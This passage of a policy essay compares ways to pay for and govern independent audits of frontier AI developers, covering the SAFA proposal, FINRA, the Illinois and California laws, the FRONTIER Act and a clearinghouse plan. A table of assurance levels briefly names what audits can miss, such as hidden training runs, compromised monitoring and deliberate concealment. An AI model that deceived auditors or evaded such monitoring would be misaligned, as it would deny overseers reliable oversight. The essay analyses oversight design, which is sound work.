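The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members thought it had too few resources and wanted SAFA to add its own tests. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

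A body that tests models itself needs the staff and computing that Hassabis describes, but one that only writes standards and certifies auditors could manage with a small office. Whoever pays the auditors would then bear the large costs, and Hassabis's reason for industry funding would hardly apply to SAFA.

By early December 2026, there was no confirmed launch of SAFA and no public account of its budget or funders. The three founding companies are the most likely funders, but that is an inference. The companies were still looking for people to run it. The working group had discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, although the group had not approached everyone on its lists. METR takes no payment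 from AI companies, so if Barnes advised a body that those companies control, METR would have a new tie to them.

The companies have firmer dates for a different arrangement, the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. The accord doesn't name the outside auditors or specify what they must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. If they keep to these dates, the auditors may start work before SAFA has written any standards for them.

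Meta signed the accord even though Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety. ETV Bharat reports that he thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. The accord fits that view better than SAFA does, because each company can still choose its own auditor.

### What the plans take from FINRA

FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' association NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Its legal basis is a 1938 act of Congress that allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and more than 3,000 firms are members.

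FINRA's income is more than $1 billion a year, most of it from the firms it regulates. Their regular fees depend on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. FINRA also charges for particular services, such as registering brokers and reviewing advertisements. Fines bring in much less, usually tens of millions of dollars. FINRA keeps this money, which could tempt it to fine too much. Its policy is to leave fines out of decisions about staff pay.

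Under its by-laws, the board must have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the largest can't take them all.

The SEC controls FINRA in several ways. FINRA must file its rules with the SEC, including fee changes, and most of the important ones need SEC approval. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. Firms that lose these appeals can then appeal to a federal court. FINRA's penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion, and an expelled firm can no longer do ordinary brokerage business with the public.

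An AI body would take over some of these features but not others:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Members' fees, plus fines | Mostly from industry; no formula | Not public |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary, then a condition of US deployment | Membership rules undecided |
| Number of firms | More than 3,000 | The few that build frontier models | Three founders |
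| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not public |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Later, no US deployment without a pass | Not set out |

TechCentral describes a board with an independent majority, but Hassabis's essay says only that the board would include independent experts. A twelve-member board with three independents would fit that wording and still leave the companies in control.

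FINRA also does a different job from the one he has in mind. It mostly checks how firms behave, by examining their records and watching their trades, and doesn't decide whether each new investment is safe enough to sell. An AI body would judge individual products before release. A brokerage firm can usually keep trading during an inspection, but a developer whose model is under review may be losing sales every day. Members of an AI body would therefore have a stronger reason than FINRA's members usually do to press for quick and favourable results.

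SAFA takes over even less. Companies would presumably fund a private body that sets their rules, as securities firms fund FINRA, but FINRA can compel firms to join and pay, and it answers to the SEC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned in July that the design choices then being made would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator was viable and effective.

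### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have pooled money for testing before, on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support to identify good safety practices, advance research and share information. In October 2023 its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. That total included money from several philanthropists and foundations and was not broken down by donor, so the companies' share may have been well under $10 million.

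The fund was meant mainly to support new ways to evaluate models and probe them for dangerous abilities. The companies chose the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that manages joint projects, to hand out the grants. The institute took advice from independent experts, company experts and people with experience of making grants.

The fund shows that competitors can pool safety money and let someone else distribute it. But $10 million would pay for only 50 tests at $200,000 each, which would last a little over five weeks in the example with six developers. The fund also made research grants, and its grantees had no say over whether a company could release a model, so it offers little evidence of how companies would treat a pooled fund whose testers had just recommended delaying an important product.

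### Dependence on a few members

FINRA can lose almost any one of its members without much effect on its budget. If three companies paid equal shares of an AI body's costs and one left, the body would lose a third of its income, and the other two would each have to pay 50% more to replace it. With six equal payers, the body would lose a sixth, and the others would each have to pay 20% more. A company could put pressure on the body without leaving, because the staff would know what its departure would do to their budget.

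No way of dividing the cost avoids the problem completely. Fees in proportion to revenue, as at FINRA, give the largest company the most influence over the budget. Equal fees are hardest on the smallest members. If each developer pays for its own tests, the body earns more from developers that release more models, so the arrangement is uncomfortably close to an ordinary contract between a company and its evaluator.

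Supporters of industry funding can reply that the companies' influence comes mainly from their freedom to stop paying. A law could remove that freedom, as it does for brokers. Without a law, the companies could sign contracts to pay fixed amounts for five years whatever the tests found, or put several years' money into a reserve at the start. I think this is a good reply, but the law or contracts would also have to cover computing and access to models, because a company that had paid its fees in full could still give the testers a slow connection or a late version of the model.

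### Power over a member's model

During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could release a model even if it failed the tests. Hassabis told Axios that taking part would bring prestige, since being tested would signal that a lab matters. That gives developers a reason to submit a model, but little reason to hold it back if it fails. Publishing every result would add pressure, but Hassabis doesn't say whether the body would do so.

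His main reply is that the voluntary stage would be short. Developers and the body would work out reliable tests together, and the government would then make passing them compulsory. This order is reasonable, given UK AISI's doubts that evaluations could certify a system as safe. Making a poor test compulsory could block a harmless model, or let a dangerous one through with official approval.

The second stage depends on government backing, which SAFA doesn't have. American law also limits the power of private regulators. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body shouldn't make the final decision on who may stay in business. A private AI body trying to keep a model off the American market would probably face the same objection unless a federal agency could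 review its decisions.

The proposed slowdown may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed brokers to fix their commissions jointly, largely because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates and actively used it. Three AI companies that agreed on a slowdown through SAFA would not have that defence.

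Some people doubt that the companies want a body with real power. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern, and that this may not solve the problem. SAFA's founders could answer this criticism by agreeing beforehand not to release any model that fails a specified test. No such agreement was public by early December.

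Other critics, by contrast, told TechCentral they worry that the compulsory version might still let Washington switch off advanced models, but through a smoother procedure than June's export controls.

### Smaller and open-source developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them and who takes part. Bessent, whose own plan resembled FINRA, told a congressional committee that large labs must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules meant to restrain them. He said such capture would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

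As a partial answer, Hassabis proposes that start-ups and universities whose models fall below the thresholds face no review, and that open-source developers have representatives on the board. SAFA also seems likely to start with a narrow scope. 李 reports that the working group didn't expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

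Choosing the threshold for the exemption involves a trade-off. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, so if the threshold stays fixed, smaller developers will soon cross it and have to pay for membership and wait for reviews. If it rises as the best models improve, those developers remain exempt, but so does a model that would have counted as dangerous a year earlier. Hassabis prefers a rising threshold, which leaves a growing number of capable models untested.

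One solution would be to set the testing threshold separately from the fee. The threshold could depend on specific dangers, such as a model's ability to break into a company's network without help, and stay fixed until defences improved. The fee could depend on revenue, so that larger companies would pay to test a small developer's dangerous model. This would address much of Gomez's objection to the cost, though he would still want a say in what the tests were.

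### Developers outside the United States

Hassabis wants the same rules for every frontier model, wherever it is developed. He would enforce them by restricting access to the American market, which works best on companies that sell there. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. A ban on deployment might stop American companies from offering such a model, but it wouldn't stop people elsewhere, or determined users in the United States, from running it.

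The gap between American and Chinese models is also now small enough for a delay to matter. A few days after Hassabis published his essay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Eastland and Cook describe as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, blamed such competition partly on the American push for government approval of models. The delay from the review itself should be modest, since the limit is 30 days and a developer could use some of that time for its own final checks. A failed test could delay a release for much longer.

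Hassabis presents the American body as a first step towards shared international standards. Other governments might accept its results if they could inspect its methods and repeat some of the tests, and institutes such as UK AISI already have the staff to do that. SAFA would find it harder to persuade them. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. The plan for SAFA, which emerged two days later, did not include oversight even by the American government.

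## The case for each company hiring an approved verifier

In a market for verification, each developer would choose and pay a government-approved verifier, much as companies hire accountants to audit their books. Supporters think outside testing would grow faster this way than through an industry standards body, which can't start work until competing companies agree on its budget, board and tests.

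The policy non-profit Fathom introduced a version of this plan in June 2025. It wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom has praised the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but it also helped draft it.

### What a market might do better

The most practical argument for a market of verifiers is speed. Existing evaluators can expand as soon as they have customers, while a new central body has to recruit its whole staff. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

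Vals AI, however, builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, which is different work from testing whether a model could help make a weapon. METR has also grown without fees from AI companies. In August it announced that it had secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison is rough because the commitments may cover several years, but it shows that fees from developers are not the only way to expand the field.

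Supporters also expect verifiers to keep up with the technology better than a fixed rule could. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act because it would license verifiers and leave detailed technical standards out of the law. If a law had capped each test run at 10 million tokens, for instance, testers would have missed the hacking tasks that models solved only at 50 million, whereas a verifier could raise its own cap within a week.

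Competition will improve the tests only if the developers who buy them want better ones. But a developer mostly needs a report that satisfies the regulator, and a more thorough test costs more and is more likely to delay the launch. The government therefore has to press for quality, which it can do by refusing or revoking a licence.

Several verifiers would also be less likely than a single body to make the same mistake about every model. But if each developer hires only one verifier, each model still gets only one outside opinion. To benefit from the variety, someone would occasionally have to pay two verifiers to test the same model and compare the results.

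If each company pays for its own tests, competitors don't have to agree on how to divide the cost. In the earlier example, 20 tests of $200,000 on each of four models cost a developer $16 million a year in computing. The FRONTIER Act's highest tier starts at revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year, so the computing would cost the smallest company in that tier about 1% of its revenue. If one company stopped paying, the others' tests could continue, although a verifier that had relied on that company might not stay in business.

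### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must have an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

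Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, but no state agency approves the auditor beforehand.

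The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit clause doesn't mention computing, and it's unclear whether "materials" would include the model itself.

The auditor may not need access to the model, and could complete the audit without running any dangerous-capability tests. The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, including the duty to follow the framework it wrote for managing catastrophic risk. That framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

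### California's voluntary system

California instead created a voluntary system through SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law on 9 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the state must certify verifiers by 1 January 2028. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), only requires the state's Government Operations Agency to have developed the application requirements, the approval criteria and the procedures for withdrawing approval by that date, so the first approvals could come later.

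An approved verifier may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must be independent of that company in its operations and management. Every year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature. The law doesn't guarantee it access or computing.

A developer might still want an approved verifier in case someone sues over harm from its model, because a court may treat an audit under a standard identified through the state's process as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This also gives the developer a reason to hope for a favourable audit. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the law would have created a state commission and included assessments against "advanced safety standards", but the enacted law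 has neither.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would not cover many dangerous-capability tests. The digest describes no exam or other test of an auditor's skill, and it leaves the parties to choose the auditor and arrange payment.

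AB 1405 bars an audit if the auditor has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Licensed accountants can be exempt from the law's independence rules because they already answer to the state's accountancy board.

Registration could be expensive for small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gave an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If fees covered all of that, each auditor would pay $250,000 to $500,000 if 20 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. The lower range is more plausible because the scheme covers more than frontier AI, but the agency has not yet set the fee.

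The two states' schedules are also poorly aligned. Illinois audits begin in January 2028, when California may have only just finished its criteria and its registry may still be a year away. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

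### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closest to the plan that Fathom wants. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It has two main levels of outside review, both based on a company's size over the previous three years.

Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk.

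That is much harder to answer than whether a company followed its own rules. The bill would have each verifier propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the verifier would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time", but it doesn't mention computing. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, subject to court review.

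A June draft differed in ways that affect the market. It had states license the verifiers and shielded them from liability, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The summary of the July bill mentions no such shield. Without one, a verifier would have to take more care, but a small non-profit might be unable to take on the risk of being sued over a catastrophe.

Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in late November that none of the federal proposals for mandatory audits had become law. If passed, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, and its sponsors name the Illinois law among its targets. OpenAI supports the bill's provision on verifiers, perhaps because it welcomes outside checks, prefers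 one federal rule to several state ones, or both.

| | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Annual audit from 2028 | None for developers | Auditors register from 2029 | Annual audit; largest developers also retain a verifier |
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer, if it wants a verifier | Left to the parties | Developer, from licensed verifiers |
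| Who pays | Developer | Developer may, at market rates | Left to the parties | Developer, in practice |
| Barred conflicts | Financial interests; pay tied to results | Pay tied to results; operational or management dependence | Relationships likely to impair independence | Financial interests for auditors; detailed rules for verifiers to follow |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | No guarantee | None in the digest | Unredacted records at any time, for verifiers |
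| Computing | None in the audit clause | No guarantee | None in the digest | None in the sponsors' summary |

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

The companies have begun to hire outsiders without waiting for these laws. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so the teams could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes this as part of Amodei's plan for slowing frontier development. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea.

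Under Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic, which has gone furthest with this arrangement, will pay for the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money to try out parts of the verifier's role.

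OpenAI said in October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had not yet disclosed what it would pay or what the assessors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report findings.

Those terms matter at least as much as the fee. An evaluator with a long contract and a fixed fee but no right to publish could work for years without the public learning anything.

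The White House accord of 29 September, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding", leaves these terms to each company. The accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but a company could apparently meet that requirement by hiring an accounting firm to check whether it follows its own procedures, without having anyone test a model.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An embedded evaluator learns a great deal by talking to the company's staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It disputed the two men's description and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of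 its safety work.

The public statements don't establish which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important about safety. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, the evaluators would hear mainly what managers wanted them to hear, even with full access to the building.

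The Illinois law would address only part of this problem. It prohibits developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who disclose violations of the law. But much of what an evaluator needs to know, such as staff doubts about how well a test worked, doesn't involve a violation. A contract could cover the rest by stating which subjects staff may discuss with the evaluator and guaranteeing that nobody will lose their job for discussing them.

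### Who would sell the service

According to CNBC, the companies are seeking support from small groups including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Irregular, which worked with UK AISI on token budgets, is one of the commercial testers. Larger firms are also in the market, including Accenture and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients.

Small verifiers depend more on each customer than large ones do. A contract worth $2 million a year would equal about 15% of the contributions METR received in 2024, but losing it would hardly affect a firm like Accenture. But large firms may hope to sell the same client much more than an audit, or may already have other business with it, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

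Small evaluators also have personal ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

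A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests. The FRONTIER Act offers a possible compromise by letting a licensed verifier subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. A large firm could hold the licence and hire a biology tester for the part it couldn't do. The specialist would then depend on the large firm for work, and the large firm would still depend on the developer.

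A verifier on a fixed fee may also have to pay for computing, in which case every extra test reduces its profit. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but Stan reports that the work used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free. A verifier with the same computing needs and a $2 million fee would have spent a fifth of the fee on computing. The developer could prevent this problem by providing a stated amount of computing on top of the fee, as long as the verifier decided how to use it.

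### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Even Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on the large labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

Even when pay tied to results is banned, a verifier can have a financial reason to avoid harsh reports. Suppose a verifier earns a flat $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report in the first year leads the developer to hire someone else, the verifier loses $8 million in expected fees. The verifier can foresee this before it writes the report, and so can its competitors.

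The Illinois ban on financial interests does not clearly prevent it either. The ban would presumably stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but an ordinary hope of future work is probably not a "financial interest". California's broader wording in AB 1405 might cover a large consulting contract with the same client. Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law bars the auditor from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit.

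Under SB 813, California could go further and limit the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one client, since its agency has to consider whether financial relationships affect a verifier's judgment. The limit would have to allow for the small number of frontier developers. A verifier that earned all its income equally from six developers would get almost 17% from each, so a 15% limit would exclude it. Specialist verifiers might have to take on other work to meet a limit that general consulting firms would meet easily.

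Publication would make leniency easier to spot, but the developer controls much of what is published. In Illinois the developer redacts the auditor's report before publishing it and sending it to the state, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows. In California a verifier's annual report covers its methods and funding but need not include its findings about any company. A published pass rate wouldn't help much, because a verifier that passed all four of its clients might be lenient or might have four careful clients.

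The FRONTIER Act has the best safeguard of the four. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document problems. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness, which would protect them but make the serious weaknesses harder to find.

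The threat of revocation works only if someone discovers the mistake. Catastrophes should be rare, so years could pass before one exposed a lenient verifier. The department would need other evidence, such as occasional repeat tests by CAISI, and would have to be willing to act on it. With only three licensed verifiers, revoking one licence could remove a third of the market and leave some developers with no one to do a compulsory assessment. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the market and on the verifiers' independence. The office could warn of a shortage in these reports, but it could not create new verifiers.

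Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. The Illinois penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one are small for companies with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the possible suspension of a model, would give developers a much stronger reason to act on a verifier's findings, but also a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.

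Simple additions to the laws would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient verifier. The laws could require a developer that changes verifiers to tell the regulator why, and could give the departing verifier the right to present its own account. American companies listed on a stock exchange already have to disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. A minimum term of several years would also make it harder for a developer to punish a verifier for one unfavorable report. The developer would still choose its first verifier, though, unless someone else assigned one.

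## The case for industry money with testers chosen by someone else

If choosing the tester lets a developer influence the result, the industry could still pay for tests as long as someone else picks the tester and sets the fee. The concern predates the current laws. In 2023, commenters told the US government that companies can capture the auditors they hire, according to *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

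Kalkar and colleagues would use a compulsory levy to make companies pay for testing without letting them choose the testers. The 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press relied on voluntary payments. An independent non-profit would manage the money, partly because competitors who pool funds can run into antitrust law. It would fund only assessors who met criteria such as a record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security.

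### A federal clearinghouse

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal version in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The clearinghouse would collect a fee from developers that opt in and use it to pay for audits. It would accredit auditors that meet minimum standards and assign one to each audit, so developers wouldn't choose their own. The government would oversee the audit firms directly. Garcia and Siegel Singh also want the money to support new firms, which now have to win their first contract from one of a handful of developers.

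They point to audits of public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board under government oversight. Their plan is stricter, because public companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private firms to do the technical work because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

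The same argument counts against a federal clearinghouse. If the president can replace the people who run it, they could assign strict auditors to companies that are out of favour and lenient ones to companies that are in favour. A proposal in Lawfare for a federal AI supervisor concedes that without truly independent agencies, the supervisor's attitude will follow the party in power. A random draw that outsiders can check would make it much harder to steer an audit, but officials would still decide which auditors are in the draw.

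### One audit from payment to report

Suppose six developers opt in and each releases four models a year. The clearinghouse pays $600,000 per audit, so the 24 audits cost $14.4 million and each developer owes $2.4 million. An audit might then run like this:

1. The developer pays its annual fee, before anyone knows what that year's audits will find.
2. It tells the clearinghouse that a new model is due. The clearinghouse lists the auditors accredited for the relevant dangers, removes any with ties to the developer, and draws one at random.
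3. The auditor records its questions, measures and criteria before it has results. The developer provides access but doesn't choose the tests.
4. The auditor runs the tests and sends the developer a draft. The developer can correct factual errors and add context, and the auditor documents its responses.
5. The clearinghouse pays the auditor $600,000, whatever the report concludes.
6. The developer's board and the regulator receive the full report. The developer publishes a summary, and the auditor attests that the summary is fair. An arbitrator settles disputes over what to leave out.

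The fee and the neutral assignment follow the clearinghouse proposal. Most of the testing and reporting steps follow the January paper by Brundage and colleagues on how audits of frontier developers should work. The random draw and the size of the fund are illustrative.

The $600,000 is the top of Brundage and colleagues' very uncertain estimate for a short audit. It would cover computing for only three tests like the illustrative hacking test and leave nothing for salaries, so the clearinghouse would have to pay for computing separately or get it free. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a precedent for getting it free. The code calls for developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A clearinghouse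 could make the same access a condition of joining.

### Keeping industry money away from the standards

A well-chosen auditor can't do much if the standard it applies is too low. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy address this in their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They would separate three functions, in both organisation and funding:

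- *Specifications* define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies may go into writing them.
- *Infrastructure* is the shared equipment for testing. The companies would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which maintains common AI benchmarks, and every evaluator could use it.
- *Evaluation* is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do it. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy and Technology its knowledge of civil rights. Together they could coordinate the existing evaluators in governments, non-profits and universities.

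They doubt that a board's make-up can protect a body that does all three, even if the board has a public majority like FINRA's. Public members can share the industry's interests, for instance if they come from a state that depends on it.

Keeping industry money out of the specifications would be fairly cheap. Thirty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year, less than a tenth of the $96 million that a body testing 24 models might need for computing. A government or foundation could pay for the specialists even if it couldn't afford the tests.

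Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are less clear about who would pay the evaluators. They exclude industry money only from the specifications, and expect the companies to make multi-year financial commitments. If some of that money goes to evaluators, someone still has to assign the work, a problem the clearinghouse would solve.

Company-funded infrastructure has its own risk. Tabassi warned on *Lawfare Daily* that a developer that knows the threshold can measure its model privately and submit it only when it is sure to pass (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The companies' engineers could help build the software that runs the tests, but the evaluators would have to keep the questions secret.

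The two plans are compatible if the clearinghouse sets standards only for auditors, and a separate body funded by public or charitable money decides what a model must pass. The Lawfare proposal would make a similar split within the government by moving CAISI's testing of unreleased models away from its standards work.

The Council on Foreign Relations article also has a better proposal for access. A single multi-year agreement would cover both a company's funding and testers' access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

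### How much independence each kind of audit needs

Brundage and colleagues tie the rules on independence to how much confidence an audit is supposed to give. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length and access | What it can miss | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of the model | Any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
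| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, partial access to the model's workings | Sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of revenue, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and records | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Payment from someone other than the audited company | Several million a year |
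| AAL-4 | Continuous; includes checks on hardware | Evasion methods that even well-funded experts don't know | Several independently selected teams | Several million a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They require outside payment only for AAL-3 audits, which they didn't expect to be feasible before early 2027 at best.

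That leaves a gap, because an AAL-1 auditor also has a reason to please the developer and relies more on what the developer tells it. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on result-based pay insufficient and want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. But they found little evidence on which alternative works best and did not recommend one. A strict rule at every level might also have stopped some audits that were already possible.

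The paper's options include a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurance suits ordinary losses better than catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. According to the paper, insurance is likely to help mainly with the risks of using AI, and less with the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

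Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes independent audits, and its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the paper's authors. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. These ties don't make the argument for insurers wrong, but readers should know about them.

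### What each safeguard removes

| Safeguard | Pressure it removes or reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Fear of losing a client's fee after a harsh report | Developers may leave the pool |
| Random or rotating assignment | Shopping for a lenient tester | The same few testers keep coming back |
| Fixed rates | Winning work with a cheap, shallow test | A tester that does less keeps more of the fee |
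| Repeat checks by a second tester | Confidence that nobody will notice a soft report | Testers may go easy on each other |
| Publication rights | The developer's power to bury or soften a finding | Some details are too dangerous to publish |
| Disclosure of funding | None directly, but readers can discount a report | The tester still needs the money |
| Limits on changing employers | Hope of a job at the tested company | Fewer people may want to be testers |

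An experiment with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these safeguards together.

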